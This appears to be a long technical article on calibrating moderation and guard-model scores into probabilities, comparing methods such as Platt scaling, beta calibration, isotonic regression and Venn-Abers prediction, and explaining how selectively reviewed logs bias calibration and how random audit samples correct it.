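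| Score | Log-odds | Correct log-odds | Correct probability | T needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | −6.09 | 0.2% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −3.89 | 2% | none works |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −1.69 | 16% | −1.3 |

No single T fits all three rows, and the negative T would reverse the ranking. Platt scaling fits them exactly, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −3.89. For a yes-or-no policy question, the intercept adds only one parameter, so a service with review labels has little reason to leave it out.

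### Beta calibration

Kull and colleagues propose a map with three parameters for scores between 0 and 1:

log-odds of p = a·ln(s) − b·ln(1 − s) + c

Beta calibration is named after the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, which its derivation uses in place of the normal distribution. A logistic regression with two inputs, ln(s) and −ln(1 − s), fits the map. Neither a nor b should be negative, because a negative value could make the map fall as the score rises. If one comes out negative, Kull and colleagues set it to zero and refit the rest.

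With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the map changes nothing. With a = b, it is Platt scaling on log-odds. Separate values for a and b allow different corrections at the two ends of the scale, since a mostly controls scores near 0 and b scores near 1. This helps when a guard model is reliable when it labels a message safe but overconfident when it labels one unsafe. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and c = 0, a score of 0.01 stays at 0.01 and a score of 0.99 falls to 0.86. If b is 0, the map levels off at the top, which Platt scaling on log-odds can't do. With c = −0.4, for example, a score of 1 then maps to only 40%.

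In tests on 41 public datasets with seven types of classifier, no other method was ever significantly better than beta calibration. The gains were clearest with classifiers that push scores towards 0 and 1, as guard models tend to. With one of these, a version of AdaBoost, beta calibration had an average rank of 1.27 among four options by log-loss, ahead of logistic calibration (2.41), isotonic regression (3.12) and the uncalibrated scores (3.20). However, the logistic curve in these tests was fitted to scores between 0 and 1. Some of beta calibration's advantage may therefore come from using logarithms of the scores, which Platt scaling on log-odds also does.

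Scores of exactly 0 or 1 break both methods, because their logarithms or log-odds are infinite. Such scores are common in logs that round to two decimals, where 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 upwards. A service should log unrounded scores, or the logits if it has them.

### Histogram binning

Histogram binning assumes almost nothing about the shape of the map from scores to probabilities. It sorts the labelled items into bins by score and uses the share of violations in each bin as the probability for every item in that bin. The analyst chooses the bins in advance, with either equal widths or equal numbers of items.

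Both equal-width and equal-count bins cause trouble when violations are rare. With ten equal-width bins, nearly all traffic may fall into the lowest bin, leaving too few items in the others for a precise estimate. A bin with 2 violations among 50 items gives 4%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. With ten equal-count bins, the top bin covers too wide a range of scores. If a sample of 1,000 has 20 violations, and 17 of them are among the 100 highest scores, all 100 items get a probability of 17%. The highest-scoring items may be near-certain violations and the hundredth almost certainly harmless, but a service that blocks at 5% or above would block all 100.

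### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data. It finds the map with the smallest squared error on the labelled items, among all maps that never fall as the score rises. The *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm* computes this map ("violators" here are values in the wrong order, not policy violations). It sorts the items by score and starts with each label as its own block. Wherever a block has a higher average than the block to its right, the algorithm merges the two and assigns them their joint average. If the merged block's average is now lower than that of the block to its left, it merges those two as well.

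Suppose six messages, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Only the third and fourth labels, 1 and 0, are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them into a block with an average of 0.5. It then stops, because 0.5 is above the 0 to the block's left and below the 1 to its right.

| Score | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
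| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The map now gives scores of 0.60 and 0.70 the same probability, so sorting a review queue by probability no longer determines which of those messages comes first. The original score can break the tie if the service keeps it. Items that already had the same score must get the same probability, so the method averages their labels before fitting the map.

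The map also assigns probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 at its two ends, each based on two messages. The method always gives a probability of 0 to anything that scores below the lowest-scoring violation in the sample, and 1 to anything that scores above the highest-scoring harmless item. If the service passes 200,000 messages with a mapped probability of 0, the predicted number of violations among them is 0, even if the true rate is one in a thousand, which would mean 200. A single violation among them would make the log-loss infinite.

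Both problems get worse when violations are scarce. Every block with a probability above 0 must contain at least one violation, so a sample with 20 violations can produce at most 20 such blocks, and some will contain only one violation. A block with one violation among 40 messages gets a probability of 2.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 0.1% to about 13%. If the sample had missed that violation, the probability for the whole block might have been 0.

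### Venn-Abers prediction

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) modifies isotonic regression because of evidence that it sometimes calibrates badly. To score a new message, the modified method runs isotonic regression twice, once with the message added to the labelled sample as harmless and once with it added as a violation. The message's fitted values from the two runs, p₀ and p₁, are the ends of an interval.

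Suppose a seventh message scores 0.80, between the fourth and fifth of the six. Labelled harmless, it makes the sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, **0**, 1, 1. The middle three merge, and p₀ is 1/3. Labelled as a violation, it makes 0, 0, 1, 0, **1**, 1, 1, and p₁ is 1. The interval from 0.33 to 1 is a fair picture of what six labels can establish. A service that needs one number can use the formula

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁),

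which gives 0.60 here.

The method also avoids the false certainty of isotonic regression. A message that scores 0.99, above all six, gets an interval from 0.67 to 1 and a merged value of 0.75, where isotonic regression would give 1. Suppose that in a larger sample the 300 lowest-scoring messages are harmless and 2% of the next block are violations. A new message that scores below all of these gets an interval from 0 to 1/301 and a merged value of 1/302, or 0.33%. Platt's target for 300 harmless items is also 1/302.

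*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that one of the two values in the interval is guaranteed to be calibrated, whatever the distribution of the scores. That value is p₁ if the message is a violation and p₀ if it is harmless, so nobody can tell which one is calibrated without knowing the true label. The merged number has no such guarantee. The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the new message and the labelled ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. A sample of flagged messages would break this condition.

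*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that the interval narrows quickly as the labelled sample grows. A wide interval indicates that there are few labels near that score. Its width doesn't measure how uncertain the detector is about the message, since an interval around 0.5 can be very narrow.

### Why the map needs fresh data

All of these methods need labelled items that the detector did not see in training. Suppose the chat service trains a probe on 1,000 messages. Because the probe has thousands of inputs, it may separate these messages perfectly. Platt scaling on the same messages would then fit a curve close to a step from 0 to 1, as Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) warn in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*. The probe would make mistakes on new messages, and the curve would give those mistakes probabilities near 0 or 1. Platt's softer targets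 reduce this overconfidence but don't remove it, because the training scores differ from the scores of new messages.

The simplest solution is to set aside some labelled items for fitting the calibration map. If labels are too scarce, you can split them into three parts, train the detector on two and fit the map on the third, then rotate so that each part is used once for fitting. Kull and colleagues did this and averaged the outputs of the three calibrated classifiers, following Platt's original procedure.

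When a guard model comes from an outside developer, it usually hasn't been trained on the service's own reviewed messages, unless the service fine-tuned it on them. Public benchmarks are riskier for calibration because they may have been in the guard's training data. Duplicate spam messages are also a risk, because having one copy in the training data and another in the calibration data has much the same effect as having the same message in both.

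### What the comparisons found

For years the standard advice came from Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, who tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on eight problems with calibration sets of 32 to 8,192 cases. Platt scaling was better than isotonic regression for all nine types of classifier they plotted when the calibration set had fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was always as good or better. Small neural networks were already well calibrated and neither method improved them, but it is no longer safe to assume that neural networks are well calibrated.

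The 1,000-case rule is misleading for moderation because it counts all cases rather than just positives. On average, 27% of the cases in those eight problems were positive, so 1,000 cases included about 270 positives. A service where 2% of messages are violations would have to review about 13,500 random messages to find as many.

The largest recent comparison is *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which covers nearly 2,000 experiments. Of these, 1,159 involve a yes-or-no outcome: 832 with older models on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), 314 with newer tabular models and 13 with image classifiers. Each experiment fitted the maps on one set of predictions and tested them on another. The main measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability and the label, which gets worse if a map miscalibrates the scores or loses their ranking.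 The table shows the average improvement over uncalibrated scores, multiplied by 100. Negative numbers mean the method made things worse.

| Method | Brier, older tabular | Brier, newer tabular | Brier, images | Log-loss, older tabular | ECE, older tabular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Spline | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.85 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Beta | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 | 1.22 | 0.97 |
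| Platt on log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Temperature | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 | 1.26 | 0.67 |
| Isotonic | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 | −16.22 | 1.81 |
| Platt on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.60 |
| Equal-count bins | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 | −12.52 | 2.44 |

Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to Platt's line. This suits scores that are normally distributed with a different variance in each class, but it can make the probability fall as the score rises at one end of the range. A spline is a smooth curve made of joined polynomials, fitted with a penalty for bending.

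The differences between the best methods are tiny. On tabular data, results vary so much between datasets that even the average gains are smaller than their margins of error, around 0.4 to 0.5. The choice of input made a larger difference. Platt scaling did much better on log-odds than on probabilities in all three groups, although the version Berta and colleagues took from the popular scikit-learn software library uses probabilities.

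Isotonic regression improved the Brier score but had very poor log-loss, as expected from a method that outputs zeros and ones. Drawing straight lines between the centres of its blocks removes most of the ties. This variant had better Brier scores on tabular data but about the same log-loss, because the probabilities at the ends of the map were still too extreme. ECE is a poor way to choose a method, since equal-count binning reduced it the most on the older tabular data while making the predictions worse overall.

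Berta and colleagues tested no language models. Their image classifiers are probably the closest match to guard models, since they are neural networks whose scores needed a lot of correction. Every method in the table helped on them, but those 13 experiments used only three datasets, and none resembles traffic with one violation in a thousand.

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested 21 types of classifier on tabular data. On average, Venn-Abers prediction reduced log-loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression slightly increased it. Beta calibration helped in 67% of cases and Platt scaling in just under 50%. They may have applied Platt scaling to probabilities, which could explain why it did worse than the log-odds version used by Berta and colleagues.

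They also found that three of the strongest classifiers seldom benefited from calibration. This may be partly because setting labels aside to fit the calibration map left fewer for training. A service that calibrates an already trained guard model doesn't lose training labels this way.

In a smaller test that is closer to safety work, *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a score for whether AI-generated images contained certain concepts, many of them unsafe or copyrighted. The raw score was a similarity measure, not designed as a probability. On six held-out sets of 192 images, its ECE ranged from 0.091 to 0.176. Platt scaling reduced this range to 0.057–0.107, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.039–0.081. Isotonic regression also had the better Brier score on all six sets. Each calibration map was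 fitted on 1,344 labels, and the concepts were common in the images, so this fits the older finding that isotonic regression does well when data is plentiful. On one set, isotonic calibration changed up to 17% of the decisions at a given threshold.

### An early case in moderation

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) calibrated two abuse classifiers, Perspective's toxicity scorer and a hate speech classifier by Davidson and colleagues. They used a set of 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. For each classifier, they drew 50 tweets from every 0.05-wide band of scores, 1,000 in all. Five trained annotators labelled them without seeing the scores, and the majority vote became the label.

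Both classifiers' scores were far too high. A Perspective score of about 0.7 corresponded to a 20% probability that the annotators would call the tweet toxic. For the hate speech classifier, the estimated probability never exceeded 40%, even at the highest scores. Beta calibration can produce such a ceiling, which Platt scaling on log-odds can't.

Vidgen and colleagues mapped scores to probabilities with a Bayesian spline. A Bayesian fit starts with a broad range of possible curves and uses the labels to estimate how plausible each one is. The result is a band of curves whose width shows how uncertain the fit is. Isotonic regression on the same labels produced a curve that stayed inside the band. They preferred the spline because it is smooth and shows where the labels are too few or too mixed for a confident estimate. For Perspective, the least certain region was roughly between 0.5 and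 0.8, where annotators disagreed most. The band narrowed as labels were added, but by 1,000 labels it was narrowing more slowly.

On tweets held out from the fit, the Brier score fell from 0.25, which is what predicting 0.5 for every tweet would give, to 0.06. The second figure seems likely to refer to Perspective. Individual annotators marked between 12 and 103 of the 1,000 Perspective tweets as toxic. If the majority vote marked a number in that range, predicting the base rate for every tweet would have given a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.09. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from lowering the scores overall.

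Drawing equal numbers from each band gave the annotators many more high-scoring tweets than a random sample would have. This doesn't bias the estimated probability at a given score, because the choice within each band was random. But the Brier scores were calculated on that artificial mix and would have been different on live traffic.

Vidgen and colleagues report that the Perspective team had already calibrated its scores with isotonic regression, but had not published the full details. They understood the main purpose to be keeping 0.8 a useful cut-off for moderators whenever the team updated the model. Isotonic regression can achieve that and still give the wrong probabilities for tweets to British politicians, which differ in base rate and wording from whatever data the team used.

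### Choosing a method

The number of reviewed violations matters most, followed by the shape of the distortion and the number of different values the score can take.

| Method | Violations needed | Distortion it can correct | If the score has only a few values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | tens | scores too extreme or too cautious, centred on 0.5 | keeps 0.5 fixed |
| Platt on log-odds | tens | the same, plus a wrong overall level | forces the values onto one line |
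| Beta | a few hundred | the same, with different errors at each end | fails at exactly 0 or 1 |
| Histogram binning | hundreds per region of interest | any | works well, with one bin per value |
| Isotonic | several hundred | any that keeps the order | works well, and merges values in the wrong order |
| Venn-Abers | several hundred | any that keeps the order | the same, with an interval |

The numbers are rough judgments based on the comparisons above, none of which directly varied the number of violations. Sampling error also limits how accurate any method can be. When violations are rare, the relative standard error of their estimated rate is about 1/√N₊, where N₊ is the number of violations. This is 14% for 50 violations, 4.5% for 500 and 1.4% for 5,000.

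**With 50 reviewed violations**, a service should use Platt scaling on log-odds with the softer targets. If 2% of traffic is violating, finding that many takes about 2,500 random reviews. The estimated overall violation rate could easily be off by a quarter, so fine detail in the calibration map would be mostly noise. For a severity score with six grades, it is better to merge neighbouring grades until each group has at least ten violations, where possible, and use the observed share of violations in each group. For a keyword rule, the service needs only the share of violations among items that match and the share among items that don't.

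**With 500 labels**, beta calibration is a good default. The service should also fit Platt scaling and use it unless beta calibration has a lower log-loss on held-out labels. If the smooth curve lies outside the Venn-Abers intervals over a whole range of scores, it is wrong there. For a graded score, the service can use the observed share of positive labels at each grade as the probability, with isotonic regression to correct any shares that are out of order.

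**With 5,000 violations**, a spline or Venn-Abers prediction can follow plateaus and bends that the simpler curves miss. Isotonic regression is also reasonable if the service keeps the original scores to break ties and replaces the zeros and ones at the ends. It can replace them with something like (violations + 1) / (items + 2) for each end block. If beta calibration does equally well on held-out labels, it is still preferable because its three parameters are easier to check and refit. If the service wants a separate map for each of ten languages and the 5,000 violations are spread evenly, each map has only 500.

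## What goes wrong when only flagged items were reviewed?

Reviewed items are rarely a random sample, and most of the chat service's verdicts are selective labels, given to items that A flagged. Doctors face the same problem, called *verification bias*, because they give the definitive test mostly to patients who already look ill. Fraud teams face it too. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) notes that card companies can label only a small subset of transactions in the short term and pick the riskiest ones.

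Large platforms have several routes to review. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes those at Facebook. A review task is created when a user reports something, when a classifier flags it, or when an existing task leads to others, as when a report about a page creates separate tasks for its posts. Predicted views and classifier scores can affect the order in which reviewers reach the tasks.

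For a given score s, the log gives P(Y = 1 | s, reviewed), the share of violations among reviewed messages with that score, but the service needs P(Y = 1 | s), the share among all messages with that score. The gap between them depends on why reviewers saw some messages and not others. The examples below leave out the service's random draw of unflagged messages and assume reviewers make no mistakes.

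### Review that depends only on the score being calibrated

Suppose an analyst calibrates classifier A using labels from reviewers who saw every message A scored at 0.80 or higher, and no others. Because they reviewed every message that scored 0.90, the share labeled as violations is the true share at that score. Reviewing a random third of those messages would give the same share, apart from sampling error. A's calibration map is therefore right for scores of 0.80 or higher, the only scores with labels.

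If only messages scoring 0.80 or above were reviewed, the calibration method has no labels below that score, and its results there depend on the shape it imposes. If 5% of messages at 0.80 and 40% at 0.99 are violations, Platt scaling on log-odds fits a line through these points and extends it to lower scores, which gives a score of 0.10 a probability of 0.3%. Isotonic regression has no slope to extend, so software usually extends the lowest block, and everything below 0.80 gets 5%. If 900,000 messages score around 0.10, Platt scaling predicts about 2,800 violations among them and isotonic regression predicts 45,000. A service that used the isotonic map and blocked messages at 5% or above would block all its traffic.

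The Platt figure looks more sensible, but it assumes the fitted line holds far outside the data. If A fails to detect a new kind of abuse and scores it at 0.10, the true share of violations at that score could be much higher than 0.3%. Venn-Abers prediction at least shows the uncertainty as an interval. If the lowest block has 20 violations among 400 messages, the interval for a score of 0.10 runs from 0 to 5.2%. However, the method's guarantee doesn't hold for a sample of flagged messages, so the true share can lie outside the interval.

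De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even if the data include every factor behind the earlier decisions. Those corrections usually use reviewed items to represent similar unreviewed ones, but no items below A's threshold were reviewed.

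### Review that depends on another detector

Now suppose the analyst wants to calibrate B, while A still decides what reviewers see. Of 1,000 messages with a certain high B score, A flags 200:

| Messages with this B score | Number | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| flagged by A, so reviewed | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| not flagged by A, so not reviewed | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| all | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

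The log contains only the first row, so B's map gives this score a probability of 50%, when the true probability is 14%. More labels from the same route would make the analyst more confident in the 50% without correcting it.

The 50% is correct for messages that A flags and B also scores this high, but A has already found those. The service needs B for messages that A didn't flag, like item 3 in the log, which has an A score of 0.42 and a B score of 3.0. Only 5% of such messages are violations in this example, so the map's probability is ten times too high for the messages where the service would use it.

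At low B scores, the error can be far larger. Suppose 100,000 messages have a low B score. A flags 100 of them, including 40 violations, and misses another 100 violations. The true violation rate is 0.14%, but the rate in the log is 40%. Violations are actually 100 times as likely at a high B score as at a low one, but in the log the rates are 50% and 40%. An analyst with only this log might conclude that B is nearly useless and switch it off.

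The bias disappears if, among messages with the same B score, A is no more likely to flag violations than harmless messages. That is unlikely if A is at all able to distinguish the two, unless B is close to a copy of A. A map that takes both scores as inputs would be right for messages that A flags, but there would be no labels to fit it for the rest.

### Review that depends on something tied to the label

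User reports cause a harder problem, because users often react to the violation itself or to context that no detector has. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that posts reported by Yahoo Answers users were very likely to break the rules. So reviewers who review user reports see a much larger share of the violations than of the harmless posts, even among posts with the same score.

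Bayes' rule gives the size of the resulting error. Let R be 1 if reviewers saw the item. Then

P(Y = 1 | s, R = 1) = P(R = 1 | Y = 1, s) × P(Y = 1 | s) / P(R = 1 | s),

and the same equation holds with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1. Dividing one by the other cancels P(R = 1 | s) and leaves the odds of a violation among reviewed items. In logarithms:

log-odds among reviewed items = true log-odds + ln[ P(R = 1 | Y = 1, s) / P(R = 1 | Y = 0, s) ]

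The last term is the shift. Suppose 1,000 messages have the same score and 100 of them are violations. If reports bring half of the violations and a tenth of the harmless messages to review, reviewers see 50 violations and 90 harmless messages. Violations are five times as likely to be reviewed, so the shift is ln 5 = 1.61. The true probability of a violation is 10%, but the share among reviewed messages is 50/140, or about 36%. The table gives this share for other ratios.

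| True probability | Violations 2 times as likely to reach review | 5 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |

The formula also covers the earlier examples. If review depends only on the score, the ratio is 1 and there is no shift. In the example with two detectors, A sends 100 of the 140 violations (71%) and 100 of the 860 harmless messages (12%) to review. The ratio is 6.1, which raises the share of violations from 14% among all 1,000 messages to 50% among the reviewed ones.

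If the ratio is the same at every score, Platt scaling gets the slope right and only the intercept wrong. Assuming a constant ratio seems optimistic for user reports. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, point out that some users don't report content they were looking for. For such content the ratio could fall below 1, and the log would understate the risk. At Pinterest, where they work, the share of views that went to violating content was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports.

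User reports are harder to correct for than A's flags. The service has A's score for every message, reviewed or not, but it has no record of why one person reported a message and another ignored it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that analysts could adjust for these reasons if they had recorded them, but that otherwise the bias remains. Statisticians call labels that are missing for such unrecorded reasons *missing not at random*.

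Staff can cause the same problem. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of a lender who rejects an applicant because of a court judgment that isn't among the credit model's inputs. They say it can also happen when a lender loses access to data that an earlier model used. A moderation team would have this problem if analysts pulled messages for review after a tip, or if it had retired an old detector without keeping its scores.

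Reviewing only selected cases can make risk estimates too high or too low. Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillen (2007), in *Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims*, found that a fraud model fitted only to audited claims overestimates the risk among incoming claims, because adjusters choose suspicious claims to audit. Lenders accept applicants who seem likely to repay, so data on accepted applicants understates the risk among all applicants. In the Spanish micro-loan data that Kozodoi and colleagues used, 39% of accepted applicants failed to repay on time, compared with 66% in a sample of 1,967 applicants whom the lender approved at random.

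Selection can't explain that whole gap, though. The lender accepted 39,579 applications and rejected 18,047, so even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall rate would have been 58%. The random sample must have differed in some other way, perhaps because it came from a different period.

### Which kinds of selection distort calibration?

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulates five ways of choosing which items get labelled, with 10,000 items in each. The simulated model gives every item its true probability, so any miscalibration among the labelled items comes from the selection. The table also shows AUROC, the chance that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, and precision at a cut-off of 0.5.

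| Items that get a label | AUROC | Precision | Calibration among labelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything (the truth) | 0.84 | 0.75 | correct |
| a random half | 0.84 | 0.75 | correct |
| mostly hard items, with probabilities near 50% | 0.68 | 0.63 | correct |
| mostly easy items, far from 50% | 0.91 | 0.85 | correct |
| all negatives and half the positives | 0.84 | 0.61 | model seems to overstate risk |
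| all positives and half the negatives | 0.84 | 0.86 | model seems to understate risk |

Calibration was distorted only when an item's chance of being reviewed depended on its true label, and the log-odds shift predicts the size of the distortion. If positives are twice as likely as negatives to be reviewed, a true probability of 50% is estimated as 67%, and if they are half as likely, it is estimated as 33%. The same calculation turns the true precision of 0.75 into 0.86 or 0.60, almost exactly what the simulation found. AUROC doesn't help detect the problem, because it changed in two of the three scenarios where calibration was fine and stayed at 0.84 in both scenarios where calibration was wrong.

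The results for hard and easy items are only partly reassuring. In those scenarios, selection depended on the same features that the model used, and every item had some chance of getting a label. A's map above 0.80 is close to this situation. B's map is different, because A's score isn't one of its inputs and the messages that A passes have no chance of review.

Corbin and colleagues also warn that a model fitted to selectively labelled items may look well calibrated on them and still be wrong. Testing on held-out data from the same log doesn't reveal the error. In the example with two detectors, an analyst could fit B's map on half of the log, test it on the other half, and find that about 50% of the messages given a probability of 50% are violations.

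### When selection reverses the ranking

Selection can do worse than shift the probabilities. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, whether a patient would receive a stent or bypass surgery after cardiac catheterization, an invasive test. They trained the models on emergency patients whose doctors had ordered the test.

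Among tested patients, the AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then used the same scores to predict major cardiovascular events within 30 days among patients who had received neither this test nor a stress test. For these patients, the AUROC was 0.381 to 0.478, so those with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

This happens because doctors often have information the model lacks. They may send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterization only if the symptoms or a blood test worry them. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and the model learns to treat it as a warning sign. Most people with a normal ECG are never tested, and for them the ECG is reassuring. The same could happen to B. If 60 of the 100 low-scoring messages that A flagged had been violations, instead of 40, low B scores would have a higher violation rate in the log than high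 ones.

In the researchers' simulations, the reversal occurred only when testing was selective and some cases of disease couldn't be detected from the model's input. With the most selective testing, the AUROC among untested patients fell below 0.5 once such cases made up about 35 to 40% of all positives. Models trained on patients in Chongqing fitted this pattern. Among untested patients, the models trained to predict heart attacks had an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained to predict unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.310.

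The drop from about 0.75 to about 0.43 is not all due to selection, because the outcome also changed. Schubert and colleagues tested the Chongqing models on 30-day events in both groups, which allows a fairer comparison. The unstable angina model's AUROC was already worse than chance among catheterized patients, at 0.402, and fell to 0.310 among untested ones. The model for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery did better among untested patients (0.709) than among catheterized ones (0.633).

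The log-odds formula also applies to moderation, since it works for any kind of label, but the sizes of the errors don't carry over. Corbin and colleagues chose a twofold ratio for their simulation, and a moderation service's ratio could be 1.2 or 50.

The reversal happens only if items are sent to review because of strong evidence that the detector doesn't have. For example, a victim might report a harassment campaign made up of polite-looking messages, while the detector scores each message separately. A review queue filled by another text classifier is less likely to cause a full reversal, because both classifiers use the same words. It can still flatten the calibration map badly, as in the example of B's low scores.

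Moderation teams are also less likely than hospitals to notice the problem by accident. Hospitals learn whether an untested patient has a heart attack within a month, but an unreviewed message usually has no later outcome to check. However, a service can fix the problem with an audit sample, because reviewing an old message takes only a few minutes. Medical researchers often can't do the same, because it would mean catheterizing healthy people at random.

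### Counting unreviewed items as harmless

Some teams fill in the missing labels by counting every unreviewed item as harmless. An item then counts as a violation only if it is one and reviewers saw it, so the map estimates

P(Y = 1 | s) × P(R = 1 | Y = 1, s).

Counting unreviewed messages as harmless never gives an estimate above the true probability. In the example with user reports, half of the violations reach review, so the estimate is 5% instead of 10%. In the example with two detectors, the estimate is 100/1,000, or 10%, which is closer to the true 14% than the 50% from reviewed messages alone. For A's own map, the method is useless below the threshold because it counts every message there as harmless. The service would then seem to have perfect evidence that 0.80 is the right threshold, no matter how many violations A misses.

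Moderators can miss most violations. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) searched 97 popular Reddit communities for comments that broke norms most of those communities share. They used classifiers tuned to miss almost no violations, then had people check a sample of the flagged comments. Moderators had removed only 4.86% of the violating comments in 2016–17 and 10.54% in December 2020.

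An analyst who treated every comment left online as harmless would get both the level and the trend wrong. An estimated 6.39% of comments broke the norms in 2016–17 and 4.44% in 2020, so the rate probably fell, although the margins of error overlap. Multiplying these rates by the share of violations that moderators removed in each period gives the rates the analyst would see, 0.31% and 0.47%, a rise of about half.

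The error also differs by type of content. Moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political comments and misogynistic or vulgar ones. A calibration map fitted to these labels would understate the risk most for the types moderators tended to leave up. Leaving a comment up wasn't always an oversight, since some communities allow things that most forbid.

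People who evaluate search engines have long had a similar problem, because they often judge only the documents that at least one of the tested systems retrieved and count all others as irrelevant. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) lists bias against new systems as one of the well-known problems with this approach.

Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured this bias with six families of search systems. For each family, they counted as irrelevant the documents that no other family had found. Across four test collections, this reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems. Ten of the reversals were in one collection and eight in another. One collection had none, apparently because different families tended to find the same documents there.

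A new detector is at the same disadvantage when a team tests it on an old log. In the example with two detectors, B finds 40 violations that A missed. If the team treats unreviewed messages as harmless, all 40 count as false alarms for B.

### Automatic removals, appeals and retraining

Automatic deletion also leaves the top of the score range without review labels. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) notes that automatic deletion requires very high confidence from the classifier. If the chat service deletes every message with an A score of 0.98 or more, reviewers see only messages with scores from 0.80 up to 0.98, and A's map has to extrapolate at both ends.

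Reviewers see the deleted messages only if their authors appeal, and people with a good case are probably more likely to do so. Suppose the service deletes 1,000 messages, 950 of them violations. If authors appeal 4% of the correct deletions and 40% of the mistaken ones, reviewers see 38 violations and 20 harmless messages. Violations make up 66% of the appealed messages but 95% of all the deleted ones. The ratio in the log-odds formula is 0.1 here, so the review log understates the risk. Pooling verdicts from appeals, user reports and flags mixes errors that go in different directions, and the mix changes whenever one of these sources grows.

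Losing easy cases can also make a detector seem to be getting worse. Corbin and colleagues trained models to predict the results of three common laboratory tests, then simulated alerts that advise doctors not to order a test whose result is predictable. The alerts remove the results the model was most sure about from the data. The AUROC on the remaining tests was up to 20% below its true value, which could lead a hospital to withdraw a model that works. A moderation team could make the same mistake if it automates more of its clear-cut decisions and measures AUROC only on the items reviewers still see.

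Retraining on the same log can make the gaps permanent. Suppose classifier A scores a new kind of abuse around 0.30, too low to be flagged. Reviewers never see it, so it never appears among the labelled violations, and the next version of A isn't trained to score it higher. The log doesn't reveal the problem.

In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated such a loop for an insurer. In their model, the probability of fraud depends on two weighted characteristics of a claim. The insurer always investigates the claim with the highest predicted probability, then updates the weights. They prove that the usual fitting formulas need no adjustment when the choice of claims depends only on past data.

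The insurer kept choosing claims with both characteristics at their maximum. The fraud rate for these claims depends only on the sum of the weights, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the data as well as the true weights of 1 and 1. Over 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, the estimates settled around wrong values. When the insurer instead picked claims at random, with riskier claims more likely to be chosen, the estimates settled around the true values.

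## How can the bias of filtered logs be corrected?

The simulated insurer found the true weights once it picked some claims at random, and the same remedy works for a review log. The service draws an *audit sample* by sending messages to review at random, with a known probability, including messages that no detector flagged. This correction needs fewer assumptions than any of the others.

### Weighting an audit sample

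Take again the 1,000 messages with the same high B score. A flagged 200 of them, including 100 violations, and passed 800, including 40 violations that nobody knows about. The log alone gives 50%, and the truth is 14%. Suppose the service now reviews a random 5% of the 800. Reviewers read 40 messages and find 2 violations on average. Each of the 40 stands for 1 / 0.05 = 20 messages, while each flagged message was certain to reach review and stands only for itself:

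(100 × 1 + 2 × 20) / (200 × 1 + 40 × 20) = 140 / 1,000 = 14%

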